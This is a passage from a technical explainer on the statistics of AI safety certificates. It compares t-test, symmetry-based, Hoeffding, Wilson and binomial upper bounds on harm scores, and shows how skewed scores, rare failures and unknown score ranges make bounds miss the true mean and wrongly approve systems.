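where ρ₃ = E|Z|³, ρ₄ = √E[(Z² − 1)²] and ρ₆ = E|Z² − 1|³ / E|Z|³. The last two terms reflect how much the squared scores vary, and hence how unreliable s is. For ρ₆ to be finite the scores need a finite sixth moment, which bounded scores always have. Pinelis gives several sets of constants, and a tester may use whichever produces the smallest limit.

The table applies the best available constants to three kinds of score. Its limits for the t statistic leave out a correction for the difference between Student's distribution and the slightly adjusted normal curve that Pinelis uses. This correction is less than 0.004 at n = 100.

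| Scores | Error limit at n = 100, σ known | Error limit at n = 100, t statistic | Scores needed for a t error limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, failure rate 50% | 0.041 | 0.125 | 625 |
| Exactly normal | 0.075 | 0.74 | about 22,000 |
| Pass-or-fail, failure rate 1% | 0.40 | above 1 | about 16 million |

The Berry–Esseen limit allows an error of 0.74 even for normal scores, for which the t-test is exact. A large limit therefore means only that this method cannot prove that the t-test performs well, and is not evidence that the test performs badly. Pinelis hoped his bounds were approaching practical use, but he also suggested that the t statistic may be unsuitable when scores are strongly skewed.

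Better constants would not solve the problem for rare failures. When the failure rate is 1/n, ρ is close to √n, so ρ/√n stays close to 1 however large n is. Leung and Shao discuss an example of this kind, due to Novak, in which all n scores are equal with probability close to 1/e, or 37%, making the t statistic infinite. They use it to show that the error for the t statistic need not approach zero at extreme values of x, whereas it does when σ is known.

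A tester using a Berry–Esseen bound to certify a score also needs a limit on moments of the unknown distribution. Derumigny and colleagues assume a limit on the *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of Z, which is 3 for a normal distribution. They widen the usual interval to allow for the worst error consistent with that limit, and report the whole real line when the error is too large to correct. With a kurtosis limit of 9 and their default tuning, the two-sided 95% interval is still the whole real line at n = 5,000 but becomes informative by n = 10,000. A tester who estimates the kurtosis from the sample doesn't have to choose a limit, but loses the guarantee. A limit of 9 covers many familiar distributions, including the normal and the exponential, but not a pass-or-fail score with a failure rate of 1%, which has a kurtosis of 98.

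## Is symmetry enough for the t-test?

The t-test may not need the strong assumption of normality. In 1969 Bradley Efron studied how the t statistic behaves when the scores are only *symmetric* about their mean μ, meaning a score is as likely to fall a given distance above μ as the same distance below it. Symmetry limits the miss rate at every sample size, even if the scores have no known range or finite variance. But this limit requires a larger critical value than Student's, and harm scores are rarely symmetric.

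### From scores to coin flips

Let Dᵢ = Xᵢ − μ be the deviation of score i from the true mean. Efron worked with the *self-normalized sum*

V = (D₁ + … + Dₙ) / √(D₁² + … + Dₙ²).

The t statistic T differs from V mainly in measuring the spread around the sample mean instead of the true mean. The two satisfy

T = V √( (n − 1) / (n − V²) ).

V always lies between −√n and √n, and T increases with V over that whole range. Any limit on the probability of an extreme V is therefore also a limit for T. Efron's argument has four steps:

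1. Write each deviation as a size |Dᵢ| times a sign εᵢ. Because the score is symmetric, the sign is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever the size.
2. Hold all the sizes fixed. The denominator of V depends only on the sizes, so the only random part left is the signs, which behave like n independent fair coin flips.
3. Divide each size by the denominator to get a weight aᵢ. Then V = a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ, and the squared weights add up to 1.
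4. Let the sizes vary again. The distribution of V is a mixture of the distributions of these weighted sums, so a limit that holds for every set of weights also holds for V.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a limit. With the weights fixed, aᵢεᵢ has mean 0 and lies in [−aᵢ, aᵢ], so by Hoeffding's lemma it is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy aᵢ². The proxies add up to 1, and the rest of Hoeffding's proof gives

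Pr(V ≥ x) ≤ e^(−x²/2) for every x ≥ 0.

Reversing every sign turns V into −V without changing its distribution, so the same limit holds for V ≤ −x. This is the side on which an upper confidence bound falls below the true value.

The tester needs no range for the scores because the sizes of the deviations provide one. Taking the range from the data gave a false certificate in example B, but it is valid here because, under symmetry, the sizes of the deviations carry no information about their signs. The scores can also have different distributions, as long as they are independent and symmetric (Pinelis, 2010, *An asymptotically Gaussian bound on the Rademacher tails*). A tester could mix prompts whose scores vary a little with prompts whose scores vary a lot, provided all the scores have the same mean.

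### Sharper limits

According to Pinelis, Efron considered the exponential limit "not sharp enough to be useful in practice". The exponential method is the cause, as it was for part of the looseness in Hoeffding's bound. In 1970, as Pinelis recounts in *Exact inequalities for sums of asymmetric random variables, with applications*, Eaton compared weighted coin flips with a standard normal variable Z using a much larger class of functions than the exponentials. From this he conjectured a limit with the constant 2e³/9, or about 4.46, and Pinelis proved a stronger form of it in 1994:

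Pr(V ≥ x) ≤ 4.46 × Pr(Z ≥ x) for every x.

Bentkus and Dzindzalieta (2015), in *A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables*, reduced the constant to 3.18 and showed that no smaller constant works. Two coin flips with equal weights give V = √2 with probability 1/4, while a standard normal variable exceeds √2 with probability 0.0786, so the constant must be at least 0.25/0.0786 ≈ 3.18. Their proof removes the largest weight and applies the result for n − 1 flips to the rest. When this fails because all the weights are small, they use a Berry–Esseen bound.

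A constant of 3.18 is still too large far out in the tail, where the worst case approaches the normal distribution. Pinelis proved that

Pr(V ≥ x) ≤ Pr(Z > x) + 14.11 φ(x) / (9 + x²),

where φ is the standard normal density. The ratio of this limit to the normal tail rises to 3.61 near x = 2.46 and then falls toward 1. In the range that matters for certificates, it drops below 3.18 only when x passes about 4.9, which corresponds to a nominal error rate of about two in a million. At δ = 0.05 or 0.001, a tester does better with the constant.

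The plain normal tail is not a valid upper bound on the tail of V, even for values above 1.65, the usual range for hypothesis tests. Four coin flips with equal weights give V = 2 with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, but the normal tail at 2 is only 2.3%. Efron had suggested that the bound might hold in this range, as Walther (2022) reports in *Tail bounds for empirically standardized sums*.

### Critical values for 30 scores

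To turn these limits into a certificate, find the x at which the limit equals δ, convert it to a critical value c for the t statistic, and use U = X̄ + c · s/√n. At δ = 0.05 the exponential limit gives x = √(2 ln 20) = 2.45. For n = 30 the conversion is then

c = 2.45 × √(29 / (30 − 5.99)) = 2.69.

With the constant 3.18, x is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.05/3.18 = 0.0157. This gives x = 2.15 and c = 2.30.

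*Self-normalized deviation inequalities with application to t-statistics* (Fan, 2016) sharpens the exponential limit for a fixed n using the fact that V cannot exceed √n. The table includes the resulting critical value.

| Basis for the bound | Critical value of V | Critical value of t |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores (Student) | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| Symmetry, constant 3.18 | 2.15 | 2.30 |
| Symmetry, Pinelis's bound | 2.20 | 2.36 |
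| Symmetry, constant 4.46 | 2.28 | 2.47 |
| Symmetry, Fan's bound | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| Symmetry, exponential bound | 2.45 | 2.69 |

Assuming symmetry instead of normality loosens the bound much less than assuming only boundedness. In example A, where n = 100, the constant 3.18 gives a critical value of 2.19 and a bound of 0.322, compared with 0.317 from the t-test and 0.422 from Hoeffding's inequality. With many scores, a tester who assumes only symmetry needs about 1.7 times as much data as the t-test for the same margin at δ = 0.05, and about 1.2 times as much at δ = 0.001.

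Nobody has proved exactly how large the critical value must be. The four-coin-flip example shows that it must be at least 2 for V, which for n = 30 means at least 2.11 for t. Székely (2006), in *Student's t-test for scale mixture errors*, conjectured from computations that 2 is the exact value for V at δ = 0.05 when n is large. If so, the constant 3.18 makes the critical value only slightly larger than necessary.

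Equal weights are not always the worst case, which makes a general formula harder to find. Edelman had conjectured that they were, but Pinelis (2012), in *On the supremum of the tails of normalized sums of independent Rademacher random variables*, found a counterexample with ten equal weights and one different weight. Edelman (2025), in *Worst-case Nonparametric Bounds for the Student T-statistic*, then claimed an exact solution for continuous scores. Pinelis (2025) replied that the proof treats the distribution function of a discrete variable as concave, which is impossible because the function has jumps. A tester should not base a certificate on Edelman's critical values unless someone repairs the proof.

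A tester with a computer can use the weights in the actual sample instead of assuming the worst case over all weights. For each candidate mean m, the tester subtracts m from every score and compares the sum of the differences with the sums from all 2ⁿ ways of assigning signs to them. The tester rejects m if at most a fraction δ of the sign patterns give a sum as low as the observed one. The largest m the tester does not reject is a valid upper confidence bound for symmetric scores, because the test rejects the true mean with probability at most δ. Thirty scores have about a billion sign patterns, so in practice the tester would draw a random sample of patterns and include the observed one in it.

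### Symmetric scores that break the t-test

Student's critical value can be too small even when the score distribution is symmetric. For example, five independent scores that are each −1 or +1 with probability 1/2 have a true mean of 0. With probability 1/32, all five are −1, so the sample mean is −1, the sample standard deviation is 0 and the t bound is −1 at every δ. At δ = 0.01 the t-test misses only in this case, so its miss rate is 3.1%, about three times the nominal 1%.

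A larger critical value does not help, because any multiple of a zero standard deviation is zero. For such scores, every bound of the form X̄ + c · s/√n has a miss rate of at least 2⁻ⁿ. At δ = 0.01, symmetry can therefore justify a finite critical value only for n ≥ 7. The exponential limit gives a finite critical value for n ≥ 10, the constant 3.18 for n ≥ 8, and Fan's limit, which equals 2⁻ⁿ at V = √n, for n ≥ 7.

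At δ = 0.05, the miss rate with five scores is still 3.1%, which is below the nominal 5%. With nine scores it is too high. If two are +1 and seven are −1, the t statistic is −1.89, just beyond the critical value of −1.86. The chance of at most two +1s is 46/512, so a nominal 5% bound misses the true mean 9.0% of the time.

The error can be larger if the scores have different distributions. Suppose that 27 of 30 scores always equal the mean and the other three are each equally likely to be one unit above or below it. With probability 1/8, all three are below, the t statistic is −1.80, and Student's bound misses. The nominal 5% bound therefore has a miss rate of 12.5%. Symmetry still limits the miss rate, which is at most about 16% for 30 symmetric scores by the inequality of Bentkus and Dzindzalieta.

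These examples rely on scores that take very few values. Student's critical values are much more reliable for *scale mixtures* of normal distributions, in which each score is normal but its standard deviation is random. This class includes many symmetric distributions with heavier tails than the normal, such as the Laplace and the logistic. Székely showed that Student's critical value is valid for the whole class whenever the corresponding V is at least √3, or about 1.73. For large samples, a one-sided 2.5% test meets this condition. A 5% test narrowly fails it, but the critical value only needs to rise from 1.645 to 1.650. Heavy tails alone are therefore a minor problem for the t-test when the scores come from this class, but non-constant scores on [0, 1] never come from it.

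In *Student's t-Statistic under Unimodal Densities*, Hendriks, IJzerman-Boon and Klaassen conjectured that the uniform distribution is the worst case among symmetric densities with a single peak, at high enough confidence levels. They supported this with approximations, an inequality for finite samples and simulations, but did not prove it, so it cannot guarantee a certificate's coverage.

### When harm scores are symmetric

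Symmetry arises naturally when a tester compares two models. Suppose the tester runs an old and a new model on the same prompts and subtracts the old score from the new one on each prompt. If the models are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would leave the joint distribution of their scores unchanged, each difference is symmetric about 0, however skewed the original scores are. For example, a developer who has compressed a model could test whether the compression changed its harm scores, and symmetry would control the rate of false alarms.

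A safety test has to control a different error, that of approving a new model that is too harmful. A model that is more harmful on average is not exchangeable with the old one, so exchangeability gives no reason to expect symmetric differences in that case. The differences might still be symmetric about their new mean if, for example, the change adds the same amount to every score. But a change could make most answers slightly safer and a few much worse. If the new model scores 0.01 lower on 99% of prompts and 0.99 higher on the other 1%, the mean difference is exactly 0. A sample of 100 prompts includes none of the bad cases 37% of the time. Every observed difference is then −0.01, and so is the upper bound, whether the tester uses Student's critical value or a larger one based on symmetry.

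Symmetry is usually implausible for the scores of a single system. A pass-or-fail score is symmetric only if the failure rate is 0, 50% or 100%. In example B, the deviations from the mean are −0.01 for a pass and +0.99 for a failure, so the size of a deviation determines its sign, and the coin-flip step fails.

Symmetry restricts continuous scores in a similar way. If a score is never negative and is symmetric about μ, it can never exceed 2μ, because a value above 2μ would need a mirror image below 0. Assuming symmetry for a harm score with a mean of 0.01 therefore means assuming that no output scores above 0.02, which rules out the rare, serious failures that the test should detect. Symmetry is more believable in example A, where the mean is 0.30 and the histogram is bell-shaped, but a sample of 100 could easily contain no rare high scores even if the system sometimes produces them.

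### A t-test without symmetry

*Student's t-test without symmetry conditions* (Pinelis, 2018) extends Efron's idea to any distribution with a finite mean. Pinelis pairs each deviation x with a value r(x) on the other side of 0, rather than with −x, and chooses r(x) so that the deviations between x and r(x) average 0. The distribution is then a mixture of two-point distributions, each with mean 0.

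In his example the deviation is −1 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.1. This is the same as drawing from one of three distributions: always 0 (10% of the time), a fair coin flip between −1 and 1 (60%), or a choice between −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 (30%). A deviation of −1 can come from either of the last two, so the method randomly pairs it with 1 (probability 0.6) or 2 (probability 0.4).

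Let Wᵢ be the distance between deviation Dᵢ and its partner. Pinelis replaces the denominator of V with ½√(W₁² + … + Wₙ²), which is the same as the original denominator when the scores are symmetric. For the new ratio, V_W, he shows that

Pr(V_W ≥ x) ≤ 5.70 × Pr(Z ≥ x) for every x.

The same limit holds for the lower tail, so the constant rises only from 3.18 to 5.70. But the partners depend on the distribution of the scores, which the tester usually doesn't know. Pinelis suggests estimating the partners from the sample, which makes the method approximate again. In example B the sample contains no failures to pair with the passes, so every estimated distance is 0 and the bound is also 0.

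Pass-or-fail scores are an exception, because the partner of a pass is always a failure and the distance between them is 1 whatever the failure rate. A tester who uses this fact instead of estimating the distances gets a margin of 2.38/(2√n) at δ = 0.05. In example B the margin is 0.119, slightly less than Hoeffding's 0.122. But a tester who knows that every score is 0 or 1 also knows the range, and so could use Hoeffding's inequality directly, or the exact binomial bound of 0.0295.

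## How much coverage does the t-test lose on skewed and rare-event scores?

When scores are neither normal nor symmetric, the miss rate of the t bound depends mainly on their skewness and on the sample size. An *Edgeworth expansion* refines the normal approximation term by term, beginning with a correction for skewness. With that correction alone, the miss rate of the upper bound is about

Pr(U < μ) ≈ δ + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n).

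Here γ is the skewness of the scores, z is the normal quantile for 1 − δ (1.645 at δ = 0.05) and φ is the standard normal density. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the underlying expansion for continuous scores with enough finite moments, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Positive skewness raises the miss rate, negative skewness lowers it, and quadrupling the sample size halves the effect.

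### Why the bound falls short

When scores are positively skewed, a sample that lacks the rare large scores has both a low mean and a low standard deviation, so both the estimate and the margin added to it are too small.

The formula combines this effect with a smaller one that works in the opposite direction. Let Z = √n(X̄ − μ)/σ be the distance of the sample mean from the true mean in true standard errors. When γ is positive, Z is slightly skewed to the right, so very low values of Z are rarer than under a normal distribution. A tester who knew σ would therefore have a miss rate of about

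δ − γ(z² − 1)φ(z) / (6√n),

which is below δ whenever z is greater than 1.

But the tester has to use s, which tends to be low when X̄ is low. At a given Z, the ratio s/σ is on average about 1 + γZ/(2√n). The t bound misses when Z falls below −z · s/σ, which is about −z + γz²/(2√n) near Z = −z. This higher cutoff adds γz²φ(z)/(2√n) to the miss rate. As multiples of γφ(z)/(6√n), the two corrections are −(z² − 1) and 3z², which sum to 2z² + 1.

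For scores with a skewness of 5 and n = 100, a bound with a nominal 5% miss rate would miss the true mean about 3.5% of the time if the tester knew the standard deviation σ. Using the sample standard deviation s instead adds 7.0 percentage points, bringing the miss rate to 10.5%. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* points out that the correlation between the sample mean X̄ and s stays the same as n grows, and that the t statistic is twice as skewed as X̄, in the opposite direction. The correlation matters less in larger samples only because X̄ and s both vary less.

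### From skewness to miss rates

To keep the excess below a tenth of δ, so that a nominal 5% bound misses at most 5.5% of the time, the formula requires

n ≥ ( γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (0.6δ) )².

The table shows the results of both formulas for three kinds of score. The first kind follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for scores between 0 and 1, with the same mean and standard deviation as example A.

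| Scores | Skewness | Miss rate at n = 100, nominal 5% | Miss rate at n = 100, nominal 1% | Scores needed, nominal 5% | Scores needed, nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, mean 0.30, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.36 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64 | 365 |
| Exponential | 2 | 7.2% | 2.1% | 1,900 | 11,000 |
| Strongly skewed | 5 | 10.5% | 3.6% | 12,000 | 69,000 |

The required sample size grows with the square of the skewness. It also grows quickly as δ shrinks, because skewness distorts the t statistic's distribution more in the far tail than closer to the center. With a skewness of 5 and 100 scores, the miss rate is about twice δ when δ is 5%, 3.6 times δ at 1% and 6.6 times δ at 0.1%. A tester who picks a smaller δ to be cautious gets a lower miss rate, but it exceeds δ by a larger factor.

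The t-test can require far more observations than the textbook rule of 30. For exponential data with a nominal error of 2.5% on each side, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* calculates that about 4,600 observations are needed to keep the error within 10% of that level. In its simulations, the t interval needed about 4,800.

Negative skewness makes the bound conservative. With a skewness of −2 and 100 scores, a nominal 5% bound misses about 2.8% of the time. Scores have this shape if a system usually does serious harm and occasionally behaves well, and the t-test then fails to approve some safe systems that a tighter bound would approve. Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi cite a 1993 study by Chaffin and Rhiel in which a one-sided t-test likewise rejected the null hypothesis too often when the scores were skewed away from the rejection tail, and too rarely when they were skewed toward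 it. A safety test approves a system when the t statistic is low enough, so it approves unsafe systems too often when harm scores are right-skewed.

### Two-sided tests hide the error

A two-sided interval can have accurate overall coverage even when each end misses at the wrong rate. For 100 exponentially distributed scores, a 90% interval should miss 5% of the time on each side. The formula gives miss rates of 7.2% for the upper end and 2.8% for the lower, which still total 10%. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) similarly notes that skewness distorts one-sided tests but that its effects cancel in two-sided tests. A study that reports only two-sided coverage is therefore weak evidence that the upper bound in a certificate has the right coverage.

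Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, measured the t-test's false-alarm rate in each tail on data from a large online platform. One metric, the time each user spent live-streaming, is zero for most users and many hours for a few, with a skewness of 5.09. They drew two groups at random from the same data 10,000 times, so any significant difference was a false alarm. The false-alarm rate should have been 2.5% in each tail. With 200 users in one group and 2,000 in the other, the test wrongly found a higher mean in the larger group 5.4% of the time and a lower one 1.0% of the time.

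The smaller group causes most of this imbalance. It often contains too few heavy users, which lowers both its mean and its standard deviation, as in a safety test whose sample lacks the worst outputs. With 850 and 8,500 users, the two rates were 3.4% and 1.7%. Someone who checked only their total, 5.1%, would have concluded that the test was working.

### Where the formula breaks down

The first-order formula is unreliable when γ/√n is large, because the terms it leaves out are then too large to ignore. Gong and colleagues work out the next term for comparisons of two groups. The corresponding term for a single sample raises the estimated miss rate from 10.5% to about 13% when the sample is 100 scores from a gamma distribution with skewness 5.

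Pass-or-fail scores cause a further problem, because the expansion assumes that scores vary continuously. With 100 verdicts, the t bound can take only 101 values, one for each possible number of failures. It is 0 with no failures, 0.027 with one and 0.043 with two. If the true failure rate rises from just below 0.027 to just above it, the bound from every sample with one failure goes from correct to too low.

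The next table compares the formula with exact miss rates, calculated from the binomial distribution for 100 verdicts at a nominal 5%.

| True failure rate | Skewness | Miss rate from the formula | Exact miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 4.1 | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| 3% | 5.5 | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| 2% | 6.9 | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 15.9% | 36.6% |
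| 0.1% | 31.6 | 39.8% | 90.5% |

The formula is fairly accurate for failure rates down to about 5%. Below that, the exact rate fluctuates and then rises far above the formula's estimate.

The 1% row is the system in example B. With 100 scores, 37% of samples contain no failures, and the t bound for those samples is 0. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 63%, whether the tester asks for 95% or 99.99% confidence.

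More data makes an all-zero sample less likely, but the miss rate still jumps with small changes in the true failure rate. With 1,000 verdicts, the bound meant to miss 5% of the time misses 6.6% of the time when the true failure rate is 1% and 12.3% of the time when it is 1.01%. In *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta studied the closely related interval that uses a normal multiplier and concluded that its coverage is "persistently poor".

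How much this matters to a safety test depends on the threshold τ. An all-zero sample leads to a wrongful approval only if the true failure rate is above τ, so with n pass-or-fail scores, the probability of such an approval is less than (1 − τ)ⁿ. For 100 scores, this bound is about 0.003% at a threshold of 10% and 61% at the 0.5% threshold in example B.

Collecting enough data to make an all-zero sample unlikely does not fully solve the problem either. For a system just above a 0.5% threshold, 598 scores reduce the probability of an all-zero sample to 5%. The exact binomial test would approve the system only if all 598 scores were passes. The t-test would also approve it after one failure, because the t bound would then be 0.44%, which is still below the threshold. The t-test therefore wrongly approves such a system about 20% of the time, four times the nominal rate.

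### The worst case over all distributions

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, calculated the coverage of several intervals for scores that can be 0, ½ or 1, using all 3,321 ways of dividing the probability among the three values in steps of 1/80. For each distribution, Abraham summed the probabilities of all the outcomes whose interval contains the true mean, so the results have no simulation error. The lowest coverage of the nominal 95% two-sided Student interval was as follows.

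| Scores in the sample | Lowest coverage on the grid | 1 − (79/80)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 30 | 31.4% | 31.4% |

The last column shows where the coverage figures come from. Suppose a score is 1 with probability 1/80, the smallest nonzero probability on the grid, and 0 otherwise. All n scores are then 0 with probability (79/80)ⁿ. When that happens, the interval is the single point 0, which misses the true mean of 1/80. Almost every other sample gives an interval that covers the mean, so the coverage is very nearly 1 − (79/80)ⁿ.

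These minimums therefore depend on the grid. A grid with steps of 1/800 would include a failure rate of 1/800, for which coverage at n = 30 is only 3.7%. At any fixed sample size, coverage approaches 0 as the failure rate approaches 0, so the worst-case coverage of the t bound over all distributions on [0, 1] is zero at every n. Intervals with guaranteed coverage stay at or above 95% on any grid.

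Worst-case coverage of zero means that no sample size makes the t bound valid for every bounded score, so a tester who relies on it needs some other reason to rule out rare failures. It does not mean that the bound usually fails. In the extreme cases the true mean is close to 0, so the bound is wrong by very little and a certificate with a moderate threshold would still be correct.

### Simulations

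Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, simulated upper bounds for uniform, beta and pass-or-fail scores at various sample sizes and confidence levels. For each combination, they drew 10,000 samples and counted how often the bound was at or above the true mean. In the worst result they describe, an 80% bound from Student's method held only about 60% of the time.

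Skewness alone probably does not explain such a large shortfall. One of the cases, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 5, has a skewness of 1.2. With ten scores, the Edgeworth formula predicts 76% coverage for a requested 80%. Coverage can be much lower for pass-or-fail scores. If the failure rate is 10%, ten scores are all passes 35% of the time, so coverage cannot exceed 65%.

Learned-Miller and Thomas also found, as expected, that the t bound was too optimistic for right-skewed scores and too conservative for left-skewed ones.

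Bowyer and colleagues simulated language-model evaluations by drawing 100 true accuracy rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets of right-or-wrong answers at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

These intervals used the normal multiplier, 1.96, instead of Student's, which is 1.98 for 100 questions and would make the interval only about 1% wider. When the answers are all correct or all wrong, the interval has zero width with either multiplier. If the true accuracy is uniformly distributed, every number of correct answers from 0 to N is equally likely, so this happens with probability 2/(N + 1). This caps the average coverage of both intervals at 50% for 3 questions, 82% for 10, 94% for 30 and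 98% for 100. At 100 questions, coverage is 7.5 percentage points below 100%, and these samples account for about 2 of those points.

The average of 92.5% also overstates coverage for systems that rarely fail. With 100 questions, coverage is at most 63% for systems with a failure rate below 1%, but these make up only 1% of uniformly drawn systems. The rest of the average comes from systems for which the normal approximation works better.

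In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues also tried Student's multiplier on the difference in accuracy between two models. Coverage improved, but with few questions the intervals were more than 1 wide, which is too wide to be much use for a difference that must lie between −1 and 1.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The simulations covered pass-or-fail verdicts, continuous scores in [0, 1] and ratings from 1 to 5, and included distributions with many zeros and random subsets of real benchmark results. Arawjo does not recommend the plain t interval for the average of any of these score types. For numeric scores, Arawjo recommends a t interval combined with a logit transformation, which stretches the ends of the [0, 1] range. For verdicts, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval,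 which Bowyer and colleagues also favor.

The Wilson interval tests each candidate failure rate using the standard error that rate implies, so it does not shrink to a point when every score is 0. In example B, its one-sided upper bound is 2.6%, which covers the true failure rate of 1%. But the interval is still an approximation, and its bound is slightly below the exact binomial bound of 2.95%. A system with a failure rate of 2.64% would pass 100 tests in a row 6.9% of the time, and each time the Wilson bound would fall below the true rate, so in this case it misses more often than the nominal 5%.

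### Correcting for skewness

A tester can add the skewness correction to the bound itself. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives an adjusted t interval, whose upper end is

U = X̄ + (s/√n) · ( t + γ̂(2t² + 1)/(6√n) ),

where t is the Student multiplier and γ̂ is the skewness of the sample. For 100 scores with γ̂ = 5, the multiplier rises from 1.66 to 2.20. Another option is the *bootstrap t*, which resamples the scores with replacement thousands of times, computes the t statistic each time, and uses the quantiles of those values instead of Student's.

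Both methods reduce the error from order 1/√n to order 1/n, a large improvement for moderately skewed data. In the simulations with exponential data, the ordinary t interval needed about 4,800 observations to bring the error rate in each tail within 10% of its nominal value, while the adjusted interval needed 220 and the bootstrap t interval needed 101.

The results are weaker when the skewness is extreme. Gong and colleagues applied a related correction to the number of videos that users published, which had a skewness of 14.94. With 9,000 users split unevenly between two groups, the correction reduced the false-alarm rate in the worse tail from 5.0% to 4.1%, still above the nominal 2.5%. Arawjo advises against using any bootstrap interval with fewer than 100 items, because nearly all the variants in the simulations produced intervals that contained the true value less often than their nominal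 rate.

These corrections depend on the skewness of the sample. A sample that lacks the rare large scores is much less skewed than the distribution it came from, so the correction is smallest where a large one is most necessary. In example B, γ̂ is 0 divided by 0 and every bootstrap resample consists of 100 zeros, so neither method can raise the bound above 0.

### When the t-test is accurate

The usual defense of the t-test is that it works well in large samples unless the scores are extremely skewed. *An Investigation of the Large-Sample/Small-Sample Approach to the One-Sample Test* reports that about half of introductory textbooks use the t-test at every sample size, based on studies that reached this conclusion. But it also cites Pocock, who found that for an extremely skewed, L-shaped distribution the t statistic becomes normal only in very large samples, and two other studies that found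 skewness affects the error rates of one-sided tests.

*Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals* (2025) reports that L'Ecuyer and colleagues were surprised by how robust plain 95% t intervals were for integrals estimated from a small number of independent replicates. The t intervals beat two kinds of bootstrap interval. But each replicate was itself an estimate built from many sample values, whereas a harm score usually describes a single output.

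In example A, the defense is sound if the histogram represents the distribution well. For beta-distributed scores with the same mean and standard deviation, the t-test's miss rate exceeds the nominal rate by about 0.4 percentage points at 5% and 0.2 percentage points at 1%. Most testers would accept errors of that size to get a margin less than a seventh as wide as Hoeffding's.

The same histogram can come from a more dangerous system. Suppose 99% of outputs have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while the other 1% score 1. The true mean is 0.307 and the skewness is 1.7. Both the Edgeworth formula and a direct calculation give a miss rate of about 7%. This is still tolerable because the normally distributed scores vary enough to keep the margin fairly wide.

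The t-test is less reliable for a more consistent system. If the standard deviation of the ordinary scores is 0.02 instead of 0.10, the true mean is still 0.307, but the miss rate rises to about 35%. In 37% of samples, none of the 100 scores is a 1. The sample mean is then close to 0.300 and the margin is only 0.003, so the bound nearly always falls below the true mean. The histogram of such a sample is bell-shaped, and the sample would usually pass a normality test.

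## What happens to the guarantee when scores have no known bound?

Hoeffding's inequality and the Chernoff bound require a range that is certain to contain every score. Some harm scores have no obvious maximum, such as the money an agent loses in a run, the number of files it wrongly deletes, or the output of a learned cost model like the one Chittepu and colleagues trained. If a tester guesses the range, the certificate can be wrong far more often than δ allows.

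### A range that is too narrow

Suppose a tester assumes that every score lies in [0, 1], but one output in 1,000 scores 100 and the rest score 0, so the true mean is 0.1. With 500 scores and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.055. The probability that all 500 scores are 0 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, and the upper bound is then 0.055, about half the true mean. The bound therefore falls below the true mean 61% of the time, though δ allows at most 5%.

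In the other 39% of samples, the tester sees at least one score of 100 and learns that the assumption was wrong. The certificate is false in exactly the samples without such a score, where the tester can't tell from the data that the assumption was wrong.

With the correct range of [0, 100], the margin is 100 times as wide and the bound is at least 5.5. The bound is valid but useless, because even a system that always scored 0 would fail at any threshold below 5.5. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million scores. The Chernoff bound is much tighter here, at 0.60 for a sample of 500 zeros, but it also requires the correct range.

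Collecting more scores does not make it safe to guess their range. If a system scores 100 on one in every 1,000 outputs and 0 on the rest, a sample of 5,000 scores has a more than 99% chance of including a 100. But a system that scores 10,000 on one in every 100,000 outputs and 0 on the rest has the same mean of 0.1, and a sample of 5,000 scores from it has about a 95% chance of containing only 0s.

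### A range taken from the sample

Using the smallest and largest observed scores as the range, instead of guessing it, does not restore the guarantee, because a sample can miss rare large scores. The observed range is nearly right for some distributions, such as the uniform distribution on [0, 1], where the largest of 100 scores is 0.99 on average. But a sample of zeros gives a bound of 0, as in example B, and here 61% of samples are all zeros. Multiplying the observed range by a safety factor does not help, because a rare score can exceed the ordinary ones by more than any factor the tester picks.

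A separate pilot sample doesn't fix this either. Suppose the tester uses 500 scores to check that the range is [0, 1] and another 500 to compute the bound. There is a 37% chance that all 1,000 scores are 0, in which case the tester accepts the wrong range and reports a bound that is too low.

### Why no rule avoids the problem

In 1956, R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage proved that more sophisticated rules would also fail. Chen (2023) works through their theorem in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The theorem applies to any class of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a rule produces finite upper bounds for at least one distribution in such a class, its worst-case coverage over the class is zero.

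Harm scores are often non-negative, so negative numbers cannot be their means, but the argument still works for upper bounds:

1. Take any rule that computes a finite bound U from n scores, and any score distribution F. Choose a small probability η, such as 1%. Because U is finite, some number m, larger than the mean of F, is so large that U reaches it with probability at most η when the scores come from F.
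2. Build a second distribution, G, which draws from F with probability 1 − ε and returns one enormous score h with probability ε. Make ε so small that n draws from G contain no h with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ ≥ 1 − η.
3. The mean of G is (1 − ε) times the mean of F, plus εh. However small ε is, a large enough h makes this mean equal to m.
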